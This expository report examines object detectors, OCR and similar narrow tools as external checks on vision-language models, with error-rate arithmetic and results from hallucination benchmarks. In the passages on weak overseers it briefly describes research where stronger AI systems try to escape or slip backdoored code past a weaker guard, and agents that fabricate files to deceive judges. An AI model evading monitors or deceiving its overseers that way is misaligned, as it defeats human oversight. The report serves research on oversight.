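# Narrow perception tools as external checks on general vision-language models

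## What it means to check a general vision model with narrow tools

A vision-language model takes in images and text and can answer open questions about what the images show, but some of its answers are false. One way to catch these errors is to run separate programs on the same image, each with a single perceptual task such as finding objects or reading text, and compare their output with the model's answer. The same programs can test whether an AI-generated image matches its prompt. Researchers use such checks to measure how often models err, to correct answers, and to produce training signals. One problem with this kind of supervision is that the general model may perceive an image more accurately than the program checking it.

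### The general model and the tools

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a vision-language model as a function from visual and textual inputs to some output, often text. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a language model generates text piece by piece, and a fusion mechanism lets the language model use the image vectors as it writes. Since the output is free text, one model can count cups, explain a cartoon and summarize a chart. Current commercial models accept more than still pictures. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video as inputs, text as the output, and hallucination as a possible limitation.

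*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as any inconsistency between generated content and either the input or established world knowledge. Perception tools mainly help detect inconsistency with the input. In one of the survey's examples, a model mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, and a detector that puts a box around a pyramid-shaped building would not correct this mistake. This report uses a narrower sense, in which a hallucination is a claim that the image does not support. A claim is one statement that can be true or false of an image, such as "there are three cups".

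The output of narrow tools is much more rigid than text. An object detector returns boxes, each with a label and a score. Older detectors cover a fixed list of categories, while an open-vocabulary detector draws boxes around whatever objects a text query names. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one such detector, Grounding DINO, which receives the words "athlete" and "uniform" and returns two boxes for each, with coordinates. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that detector scores generally rank candidate boxes and are not calibrated probabilities that the object is there. Somebody has to choose a cut-off, and rewording the query can push a score across it.

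Optical character recognition (OCR) returns strings of text with their positions. A segmentation model returns masks, meaning the exact set of pixels that belong to an object. SAM 3, a segmentation model from Meta that Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, introduced, takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask and a separate identity for every match. It computes one probability that the thing appears anywhere in the image and another that a given region matches, supposing that it does appear, and multiplies them:

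$$p(\text{region matches}) = p(\text{region matches} \mid \text{present}) \cdot p(\text{present})$$

A depth estimator returns an estimated distance from the camera for every pixel. Many give only relative distances, which are enough to tell which of two objects is nearer but not how many meters away either one is.

### One caption, step by step

Suppose a model describes a photograph of a café like this: "Three cups stand on the counter beside a red kettle. The kettle is closer to the camera than the cups. A sign on the wall reads OPEN. It is a cozy place."

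The first step in checking is to split the text into claims, usually with a language model. Here the split might yield five claims: there are three cups, the kettle is red, the kettle is closer than the cups, the sign reads OPEN, and the place is cozy. This list omits two relations stated in the caption, that the cups are on the counter and that they are beside the kettle. The tools can't check a statement that was left out at this step, however good they are.

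Next, each claim needs a tool and a query in a form the tool accepts. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' procedure, a general model writes the queries and may output "none" where no tool applies. The cups go to the detector and the sign goes to OCR. The claim about distance needs both a segmentation model to outline the kettle and the cups and a depth estimator to compare the distances inside the outlines.

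Color is harder to check. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) sends questions about color to a visual question answering (VQA) model, which answers short questions about an image. Chen, Wang and colleagues send them back to the general model that also gives the final verdict. When that model also wrote the caption, it is checking its own output, so the check is no longer external in any useful sense.

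With invented outputs, the result could look like this:

| Claim | Tool and query | Output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are three cups | Detector, "cup" | Four boxes, scores 0.81, 0.77, 0.70 and 0.29 | Accept, at a cut-off of 0.35 |
| The kettle is red | VQA model, "What color is the kettle?" | "Red" | Accept |
| The kettle is closer than the cups | Segmentation model and depth estimator | Kettle 1.9 m, nearest cup 1.4 m | Flag |
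| The sign reads OPEN | OCR | "OPEN", upper left | Accept |
| The place is cozy | None | None | Unchecked |

The verdict on the cups depends on the cut-off. At 0.25, the fourth box would count and the same caption would get a second flag. The flag on the kettle shows only that the caption and the tools disagree. The caption could still be right, because depth is hard to estimate on shiny metal. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explicitly states the same limit for its own checker, which tests whether a statement is consistent with the available visual evidence and does not settle absolute truth.

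Two rates describe how well a tool does on the claims it can check. Its sensitivity is the share of false claims it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of true claims it flags. Moving the cut-off to raise sensitivity usually raises the false-alarm rate too.

Coverage is the share of a model's claims that a given tool or set of tools can check. In the café example, it is three claims in five without the VQA model and four in five with it. Coverage depends on both the text and the tools, so a chattier caption of the same photograph could have much lower coverage. Rahman and colleagues label each step of a model's reasoning as supported, unsupported or unverifiable, and trace the unverifiable steps to abstract claims, hidden objects, unclear references and complex relations. "Cozy," for example, is hard to check. Carion and colleagues list it among the subjective descriptors that make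 a phrase ambiguous for SAM 3, and mention "brand identity" as a phrase that may not correspond to anything visible.

Whoever runs the check must also decide how to score what the tools cannot verify. Rahman and colleagues leave unverifiable steps out of the score by default. The alternatives are to count them as unsupported or give them a neutral score. Leaving them out is reasonable, but a caption can then get a perfect score even if the tools checked only a small part of it.

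### Text against image, image against prompt

The same procedure can check a text against a photograph, as in the café example, or a generated image against its prompt. An image generator such as Imagen 4 takes in text or image files and puts out images, according to Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, so the prompt serves as the specification for checking the picture. Chen, Wang and colleagues treat both cases as a pair of an image and a text, where the text is either the model's response or the user's prompt. In either case, the checker splits the text into claims and tests each against the image.

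In practice, a caption can contain anything, whereas the designer of a test for image generators writes the prompts and can limit them to what the tools cover. The survey by Chen, Min and colleagues describes a benchmark of 25,280 prompts about spatial relations, all built from 80 object categories of a standard image collection. An object detector locates the two objects in the generated picture, and a program computes and compares their centers to determine whether one is to the left of the other. This design lets the tools cover nearly all the prompts, but it restricts the benchmark to prompts that a detector can grade.

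The style and typical faults of generated pictures also change with each new generator, and a detector trained on photographs may have to process things that no photograph contains. The check tests only whether the picture contains what the prompt specified, so it misses an extra hand or a stray dog unless someone wrote a claim that rules it out.

### Helping a model answer and judging the answer

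A detector's output can go to the general model, which can use it as evidence when forming or revising its answer. It can also go to a person or rule outside the model that accepts or rejects the answer. The same detector can be used in either arrangement, but the general model makes the final decision only in the first.

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of models that carry out tasks by calling software, formally separates tools from verifiers, which check a proposed action before the system executes it. The survey also notes that such systems often hand perception to OCR, detection and page-layout tools, and that people can then inspect the intermediate output. This is useful to an overseer, but the tools still serve as helpers rather than checks on the model.

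The word "verification" can hide the distinction. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), a model decides whether text and visual evidence, such as a table or chart, support a scientific claim. It may call visual tools for a closer look, but it gives the verdict itself. The prompts in *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) show this more clearly. They include a short report that an external detector did not find a certain part of an object, with a confidence of 0.03. The model gets the report either before it answers or afterwards with a request to reconsider, and it can disregard the report in both versions.

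Ren and colleagues use one detector in two ways. For yes-or-no questions, they use its evidence to shift the margin between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", so the model's original answer can still stand if its margin is large enough. For captions, they remove any object claim whose evidence falls below a threshold, so the detector's evidence decides whether the claim stays.

When a narrow tool serves as a helper, the general model can ignore its evidence, whether good or bad. When the tool serves as a judge, its mistakes directly produce wrong verdicts. Oversight in the strict sense requires a judge, because advice the model can discard doesn't constrain it.

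### When the judged model is the better observer

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise work that the supervisor could not fully judge unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the supervision of AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. An earlier definition, by Amodei and colleagues (2016), focuses on making good use of limited human oversight in training. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, describes it as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, and adds that nobody yet knows how well this works as the systems grow. The field is still mostly experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in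 production.

Narrow tools fit Engels's description in an unusual way. Most proposals pair a strong general model with a weaker general model or a person. A detector is a different kind of system from the model it checks and has no ability outside its one job. *Confirmation bias* (2025) nevertheless counts small specialized verifiers as relevant to scalable oversight, because their feedback can improve a strong language model in some respect. A general model can also check a narrow one. To build the training data for SAM 3, Carion and colleagues fine-tuned a general model, Llama 3.2, to rate the masks that the segmentation model proposed and to check that no instance was missing.

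While a general vision model is less accurate than the tool that checks it, a disagreement between them is good evidence that the model is wrong. Once the model becomes more accurate than the tool, most disagreements may come from the tool's errors, though the tool can still catch some of the model's remaining errors if the two make different mistakes. Ren and colleagues give a reason to expect some difference: a model that re-examines its own output may repeat the bias that caused the error, while a separate visual model supplies evidence from outside. The value of that evidence depends on how separate the two models are, since they may have learned from similar pictures. Training complicates the comparison further, because a model can become more accurate than the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. Image generators don't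 observe anything, so for them the comparison is whether they make mistakes less often than the tool that grades them.

"Weaker" also needs unpacking, because a tool can fall short of a general model in three separate ways.

A narrow tool may be less accurate than the general model, even on the tool's own task. For example, a detector might miscount cups that the general model counts correctly. Comparing the two on the same images can measure this, and a better detector would fix it. But a general model that writes fluent captions may still misread small print that an OCR program reads correctly.

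**Range of concepts.** Carion and colleagues report that, without further training, SAM 3 performs poorly on fine-grained terms outside its usual domain, such as aircraft types and medical vocabulary, and that it handles only simple noun phrases with one or two attributes. This narrow range lowers coverage and can also produce false alarms. An open-vocabulary detector accepts any phrase, and a low score can mean either that the object is absent or that the phrase lies outside what the detector learned. Unless someone marks the claim as uncheckable beforehand, an unfamiliar term can't be distinguished from a hallucination.

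A detector can identify objects correctly and still raise a false alarm about an accurate caption, because it does not use context to work out which objects the caption refers to. Suppose a caption says "three cups stand on the counter" and the café also has a poster of a cup on the wall. The detector correctly finds the cup on the poster and draws a fourth box with a high score, but the caption is only about the cups on the counter. Reflections in a mirror cause the same problem, as do phrases such as "the cup she just put down", which identify an object by what happened to it. A more accurate detector would not remove these false alarms and might add to them, since it would find the cup on the poster more reliably.

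## Theory: what a weaker check can reveal about a stronger model

A short calculation shows how many of a general model's errors a less accurate tool can find and how many false alarms the tool raises.

### What a flag is worth

Let $\pi$ be the share of the model's claims that are false, $s$ the tool's sensitivity (measured on false claims) and $f$ its false-alarm rate (measured on true ones). Someone who receives a flag needs a different number: the chance that the flagged claim is false. Out of all the model's claims, a share $s\pi$ are false and flagged, while a share $f(1-\pi)$ are true and flagged. Bayes' rule divides the false flagged claims by all the flagged claims:

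$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time on true and false claims alike, so $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$. Suppose also that its errors are independent of the model's, meaning it is no more likely to be wrong about a claim when the model is wrong.

A model that errs on 5% of its claims makes 50 false claims in a thousand. The tool flags 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 true claims, so 45 of its 140 flags (about 32%) are correct. It accepts the other 860 claims, five of which are false, so the error rate is about 0.6% where the tool and the model agree, down from 5% overall.

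If the model improves until only 1% of its claims are false, then out of 1,000 claims the same tool flags nine of the ten false ones and 99 of the 990 true ones. About 8% of its flags are now correct, even though the tool is as accurate as before, because there are fewer false claims to catch and more true ones to flag by mistake.

### Overruling the model and flagging its claims

If someone reverses the model's verdict at every flag, every final verdict matches the tool's, because the two already agree on the unflagged claims. The combined system is then right 90% of the time, while the model alone was right 95% of the time. For a tool that is equally accurate on true and false claims, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the tool is more accurate than the model. Deleting flagged claims, as Ren and colleagues' caption filter does, would remove 95 true claims along with 45 false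 ones in this example.

Voting can cause the same loss. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The weaker models often outvoted the best one when it was right, although disagreement among the models could still have shown which questions to recheck.

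Flagging uses disagreement in this way, leaving the model's claim in place until someone reviews it. Among a thousand claims with a 5% error rate, a person would review 140 flags to find 45 errors, or about three reviews per error, compared with 20 if claims were checked at random. At a 1% error rate, flagging takes 12 reviews per error instead of 100. The search stays efficient as the model improves, but at ten seconds a flag, total review time falls only from about 23 minutes to 18, because most reviews come from false alarms on true claims.

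The reviewer could be a person, a slower but better tool, or another general model. The original model could also look again at an enlarged part of the image, but it would be judging its own work. If the flag comes with a box or a line of recognized text, a person at least knows where to look.

### When the tool and the model make the same mistakes

The low error rate among agreed claims depends heavily on independence. If the tool misses half of the model's errors and still flags 10% of true claims, 25 of the 880 claims it accepts are false, an error rate of about 2.8%.

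| Model's error rate | Share of the model's errors the tool flags | Flags per 1,000 claims | Share of flags that are right | Error rate among agreed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 140 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 108 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 120 | 21% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 10% | 100 | 5% | 5.0% |

When the tool flags 10% of the errors, it flags false and true claims at the same rate, so its verdict carries no information. If it missed every error, the error rate among agreed claims would be 5.5%, and agreement would indicate a slightly higher chance of error.

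Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the overlap as a formula. If two checkers have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if their errors overlap as much as possible. Knowing each checker's accuracy therefore leaves a tenfold range for the rate of undetected errors. Even a modest correlation can leave many errors undetected. In the case where the tool misses half of the model's errors, $\rho$ is only about 0.27.

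A detector and a general model can share errors because they learned from similar pictures. If nearly every training photograph of a laid table shows a fork beside the knife, both may report a fork on a table that has only a knife. Wrong labels in a dataset they share can have the same effect. Sometimes one system helps train the other, as Llama 3.2 did when it rated masks for SAM 3's training data.

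*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an observer by the inputs it cannot tell apart and proves that anything it computes must come out the same for all of them. This limits a checker that shares an image encoder with the model it checks. If the encoder turns a photograph with a fork and one without into the same vectors, each program that receives only those vectors must give the same answer for both photographs, so adding a second such program can't help tell them apart.

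Mahran's result also explains how a weaker tool can help. An extra checker sharpens an evaluation only if it separates inputs that the existing checkers confuse. A weaker checker can do this because a stronger one doesn't necessarily make all the same distinctions. For example, a text reader might tell a blurred 3 from a blurred 8 where the general model cannot, even if the general model is better at almost everything else. Average accuracy alone doesn't show whether a tool adds such distinctions.

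How much a shared encoder matters depends on where the general model's errors arise. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) looked for internal traces of an object and of its color, material or shape in two fairly small models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using more than 6,000 images. It estimates that the model had encoded the necessary evidence but failed to use it in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. A detector built on the same encoder could in principle catch many of these errors, since the information is available to it. The argument from shared encoders applies most strongly to the remaining errors, which would make up a larger share if a model learned to use its evidence better.

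### How much overlap there is between models

Most of the measurements of overlap compare language models on text. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that earlier researchers designed for comparing image classifiers with people:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that independent errors would produce. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of items. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

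A study of 130 language models found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even when they come from different developers. Judge models also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Llama scored 51%. In training, weak supervisors helped a stronger model most when the two made different mistakes.

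Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. For a Llama vision-language model and a related text-only Llama, the figure was 97%. The questions were text, so these figures don't measure shared mistakes about pictures. They are relevant to checking procedures that use a language model to split captions into claims, because a language model closely related to the general model may misread a sentence in the same way.

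Adding checkers doesn't necessarily add independent evidence. The panel of nine language-model judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as 2.18 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of the test items, about 5%, when we would expect fewer than one if their errors were independent.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, mainly using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On average, disagreement between two readers exposed only about four in ten of the more accurate reader's mistakes. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both readers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families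 than for pairs from the same family. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors. The rest coincide by chance, because both readers make many mistakes.

A detector differs from a general model in both training objective and output, more than two language models differ from each other. This is a reason to expect their errors to overlap less, though none of these studies measures that overlap. A very inaccurate detector would still miss many errors, however different it is from the general model.

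### Weak overseers in experiments and proofs

The calculation for the 1% model kept the tool's sensitivity at 90%, which may be too high, because a better model's remaining errors can be harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. On mathematics, one checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If a model errs 5% of the time, a check with a sensitivity of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would lower the error rate only to 4.6% among agreed claims.

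Zhou and colleagues trace the drop to the form of the errors. Weak models contradict themselves, which a checker can detect without solving the problem. A stronger model may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. Checkers also rejected more correct solutions when the problems were harder. In 39.1% of these rejections on the hard problems, the checker had worked out its own answer for comparison and got it wrong.

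Engels studies oversight as a contest between a stronger system that tries to evade control and a weaker guard. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for its role in the game, and the guard's chance of winning is

$$P(\text{guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ is the guard's rating and $E_H$ its opponent's. In the model, skill at a game is flat at low general ability, rises with ability over some range, and then levels off. A 400-point gap in general ability leads to very different predictions depending on the game, even with the best number of intermediate overseers. The guard succeeds 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape, 10.0% in finding hidden code, 13.5% in a game of secret identities and 51.7% in judging a debate, where guessing would already give 50%. Stronger models were better at writing working backdoors in code, but once a backdoor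 worked, it was no more likely to get past the guard. So even in a contest, greater general ability doesn't always make errors or tricks harder to detect.

All of this concerns finding individual errors. An evaluator may instead want to know how often a model errs, and a weak checker has a different limit there. Suppose people label a small random sample of the model's outputs and a tool judges a very large number. The evaluator can use the labeled sample to estimate the tool's average bias and then subtract it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method of this general kind can make the human labels worth more than

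$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

times their number, where $r$ is the correlation between the true scores and the tool's. They also prove that $r^2$ is at most one half when the tool's verdicts are right no more often than the model is. The tool can then do no better than double the value of the human labels, however many verdicts it produces.

In the example with a 5% error rate, the multiplier is only about 1.34, so a thousand human labels would be as useful as about 1,340 without the tool. At a 1% error rate, the multiplier falls to 1.07, so the tool is almost useless for measuring how many errors there are, even though it cuts the number of reviews per error found from 100 to 12.

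A weak judge can also reverse a ranking. If several models answer yes-no questions and all of them are right wherever the judge is right, they differ only on the questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks every correct answer to those questions as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues show that rankings can become unreliable even without a full reversal, and even with a judge that is right 79% or 84% of the time.

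They name two ways around their limit: tasks where checking is much easier than doing, and specialized evaluators with plenty of training data. Narrow perception tools could qualify either way, but only for tasks where they are more accurate than the model. If a tool makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

### What carries over to images

Bayes' rule and the overlap formula apply unchanged to images. The measured rates do not, because the experiments used text and the checkers were mostly language models. Some of the mechanisms behind those rates don't apply to images either.

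A fluent argument can mislead a language model that reads it, but a detector receives only the word "cup" and the pixels, so the caption's style and consistency don't affect its output. *FormalJudge* (2026) reports a somewhat similar experiment with text. A small language model extracts single facts from the record of an AI agent's work, and a logic program combines them into a verdict. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this method stayed accurate on deceptive agents ten times as large, whose fabricated files and reasoning misled ordinary judges. The comparison with perception tools is imperfect because the small model still reads text that the agent wrote and could be misled by it, as could a language model that turns captions into detector queries.

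Difficulty probably does carry over, because as general models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors will presumably involve small, blurred or half-hidden objects, which are also hard for detectors. A detector also resembles the checkers that worked out their own answers, because it always produces its own reading of the image and rejects whatever differs from it. On difficult pictures it may therefore both miss more errors and raise more false alarms.

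Engels's results apply less directly. A model that miscounts cups isn't evading the detector, although training against the detector could reward behavior similar to evasion. A detector also has no general ability to plot on the horizontal axis of Engels's curves. The leveling-off of those curves is still relevant, because once a tool counts clearly visible cups almost perfectly, a general model cannot do much better at that task.

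Checking a generated image is often easier than producing it. For example, verifying that an image shows a red cube to the left of a blue ball is much easier than drawing the scene. But checking a caption that says "there are three cups" usually means counting the cups again.

### When a weaker check stays useful

The flags alone can't show whether errors remain independent, because errors that the model and the tool share produce no flag. To find out, people have to label a random sample of the claims that the tool accepted. In the 5% example, 500 such claims would contain about three errors under independence and about 14 if the tool missed half of the model's errors.

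Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that needs no labels. They ask two checkers about a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error. The test works poorly for many perception tools because their answers are consistent even when wrong. For example, a program that compares two estimated distances will never accept both "the kettle is closer" and "the cups are closer".

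The tool's accuracy also has to hold on new inputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate of how well a model performs, and allows them to differ between groups of outputs because judges are often uneven. In the simplest version of such a correction, if the tool flags a share $g$ of all claims, the model's error rate is

$$\pi = \frac{g-f}{s-f}$$

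With 14% of claims flagged, $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, this gives the correct 5%. But if the false-alarm rate on a new kind of picture is 12% and the evaluator keeps using 10%, the estimate rises to 7.4%. For a model that errs on 1% of its claims, the same mistake gives an estimate of 3.5%. Small changes in the tool's false-alarm rate cause larger relative errors as the model improves, so human audits of an aging detector have to measure that rate again.

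However accurate the tool is, it can catch errors only in the claims it can check. If it can check only 600 of the thousand claims, and the model errs on 5% of claims of every kind, the tool misses three of the 30 errors in the claims it checks and never examines the other 20. Even perfect review of every flag leaves 23 false claims. More would remain if the model's errors were concentrated among the claims that no tool can check. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for choosing among several answers, which depends on how much information the checks add.

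Asking a language model which claims a tool can check is risky, because if the model wrongly says the tool can check a claim, the tool will return a meaningless verdict. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a study of 73 rules for a credit agent, every model tested tended to say that a verifier could check things that required judgment. The study was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. People can reduce the risk by testing each tool on each type of claim beforehand.

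Finally, someone has to decide which flags are right, and this gets harder as the model improves. Reviewing flagged claims reduces errors only if the reviewer makes fewer mistakes on them than the model did. If 32% of flags are right, the reviewer has to be right more than 68% of the time, and if only 8% are right, that threshold rises to about 92%. Flagged claims are also likely to be harder than average, so a reviewer's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to their accuracy on these claims.

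A reviewer who sees less than the model may still be able to check it with the right kind of help. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two vision-language models that disagreed about an image argued before a judge that received only text. The resulting answers were more accurate than those of either vision model alone. In text debates, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with better-trained debaters, but had no apparent gain from a better-trained adviser who argued for one answer unopposed. For a disputed caption, these results suggest giving the reviewer the image region and the tool's output along with the model's explanation, because a more persuasive explanation is not necessarily more accurate.

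## Controlled tests: checking descriptions of images with detectors and text readers

Woodpecker, which Yin and colleagues released in 2023, was the first widely known system to correct a vision-language model's descriptions with separate perception tools. It needs no training, so users can attach it to any model that describes images.

The system works in five stages. A language model, GPT-3.5, lists the main objects mentioned in the description, then writes questions about them. Grounding DINO answers questions about whether objects exist and how many there are, while a VQA model, BLIP-2, answers questions about color, action and position. The fourth stage turns the answers into plain statements, such as "There are 2 dogs." Finally, GPT-3.5 rewrites the description to agree with these statements and adds the coordinates of the detector's boxes so that readers can look up the evidence. GPT-3.5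 works only from text, and its instructions tell it to match the detector's object counts, so the detector's results effectively settle questions of existence and number.

### A ceiling set by the tools

The main test was POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Half the questions name an object that is in the image, and the rest name one that is absent. POPE has three settings, which draw the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from objects that often appear with those in the image ("adversarial"). Yin and colleagues asked 300 questions in each setting.

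| Model | Random, before | Random, after | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.0% | 87.7% | 73.3% | 80.7% |
| Otter | 72.3% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 83.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.0% | 86.3% | 56.3% | 81.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.7% | 85.3% | 55.0% | 82.3% |

The weaker models gain a great deal. In the random setting, the four models start 31 points apart and end within about two points of each other. In the adversarial setting, LLaVA has the highest score before the checks and the lowest after them. Overruling the model whenever the tools disagree with it would produce roughly these results, so a model that already answered 95% of these questions correctly would probably get worse.

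LLaVA's results in the random setting already show the drawback. Based on the published rates, Woodpecker reduced LLaVA's wrong "yes" answers from 18 to 5, but it also reduced the correct ones from 126 to 118. The net gain was five correct answers out of 300 questions.

Yin and colleagues also replaced the vision-language model with a dummy that answers "yes" to everything. After correction, its answers were 79.2% accurate on MME, another set of yes-or-no questions, with all the perception coming from the tools. Correction raised LLaVA's MME score for counting from 95 to 160 and for color from 78 to 155, but for position only from 53 to 55, out of a maximum of 200 in each category. BLIP-2 is weak at judging positions, and GPT-3.5 may be bad at working them out from box coordinates.

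Newer models have long since replaced all four models in the table, and later systems also changed the design. VisualFactChecker (2024) has captioning models propose several descriptions, checks these with a detector and a VQA model, and has a language model write a single caption from the results. Pelican (2024) breaks a claim into linked sub-claims and generates a short program that calls the tools. The program can store an object found in one step and refer to it in the next, which helps with claims about one particular cup among several.

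Other researchers who reran Woodpecker found smaller gains. *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used CHAIR, which compares the objects a description names with human annotations of the picture. With Woodpecker, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that named at least one absent object fell from 50.0% to 45.8%. For LLaVA-MORE, a later model, the drop was only from 52.0% to 51.0%. The two models started at about the same rate, so LLaVA-MORE's smaller gain doesn't come from having fewer errors to correct.

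In *A Unified Hallucination Mitigation Framework for Large Vision-Language Models*, Chang, Jing and colleagues (2024) reran Woodpecker on answers from a model called VisualGLM and had GPT-4V rate the results. The average accuracy rating fell from 5.6 out of 10 to 2.0 after Woodpecker's corrections. They traced the drop to a failure of the object detector.

### UNIHD: a general model weighs the evidence

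Woodpecker's editor has to follow the detector's count. In UNIHD, which Chen, Wang and colleagues built in 2024, a general model decides after seeing both the tools' output and the image.

After the general model has written a query for each claim, UNIHD runs the tools in parallel. Grounding DINO looks for objects, MAERec reads any text in the scene, and a web search looks up facts about the world. The general model then receives all the evidence in one prompt with the image and the full list of claims, labels each claim as hallucinated or not, and explains why.

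To test this, Chen, Wang and colleagues built MHaluBench, which contains 200 image captions, 200 answers to questions about images, and 220 generated images with their prompts. The captions and answers came from LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG, and the generated images from DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. ChatGPT split the captions, answers and prompts into claims, and three annotators labeled the claims with high agreement (Fleiss's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). UNIHD was given these claims in the experiments, so the results don't include any errors it would make when splitting a text itself.

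The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and non-hallucinated claims. Each F1 score combines precision, the share of a label's uses that are correct, with recall, the share of claims that should get the label and do. In the comparison without tools, the same general model judges the claims with either no examples or two worked examples in the prompt.

| Judge and material | No tools, no examples | No tools, two examples | UNIHD |
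|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, text about images | 75.0 | 79.1 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4V, generated images | 75.5 | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| Gemini, text about images | 62.3 | 74.7 | 77.4 |
| Gemini, generated images | 53.0 | 71.6 | 75.4 |

The tools helped in every row, by 2.5 to 5.2 points, but two worked examples helped at least as much, and far more for Gemini. Much of the unaided judges' weakness apparently came from unfamiliarity with the task rather than poor perception.

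The detailed rates are more favorable to the tools. On text about images, GPT-4V's sensitivity rose from 80.0% to 85.3%, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 21.7% to 22.3%. On generated images, sensitivity rose from 74.9% to 86.7% and the false-alarm rate from 13.5% to 15.0%. With the tools, then, GPT-4V caught more errors and wrongly flagged only slightly more true claims. The tools helped most with text in the scene and with facts, and very little with attributes, for which UNIHD has no separate tool.

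Chen, Wang and colleagues also show two failures. In one, a tool supplied wrong evidence and the general model reached a wrong verdict. In the other, the tool's evidence was correct, but GPT-4V did not change its original verdict. A single example of each can't show how common these failures are, so other researchers have deliberately inserted wrong tool outputs.

### How much of the gain is left for newer models

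GPT-4V and the version of Gemini in these tests date from 2023, and the models whose texts they judged were even weaker. The published rates imply that about 55% of the claims in the text half of MHaluBench were false. Current models make far fewer errors on pictures like these, so a flag from an equally accurate checker is less likely to mark a real error.

If UNIHD with GPT-4V kept its sensitivity and false-alarm rate on a model that errs on 5% of its claims, about 17% of its flags would be right, compared with 16% for GPT-4V without tools. At a 1% error rate, fewer than 4% would be right. The tools would still find extra errors, but a reviewer would have to check nearly as many false alarms per real error as without them.

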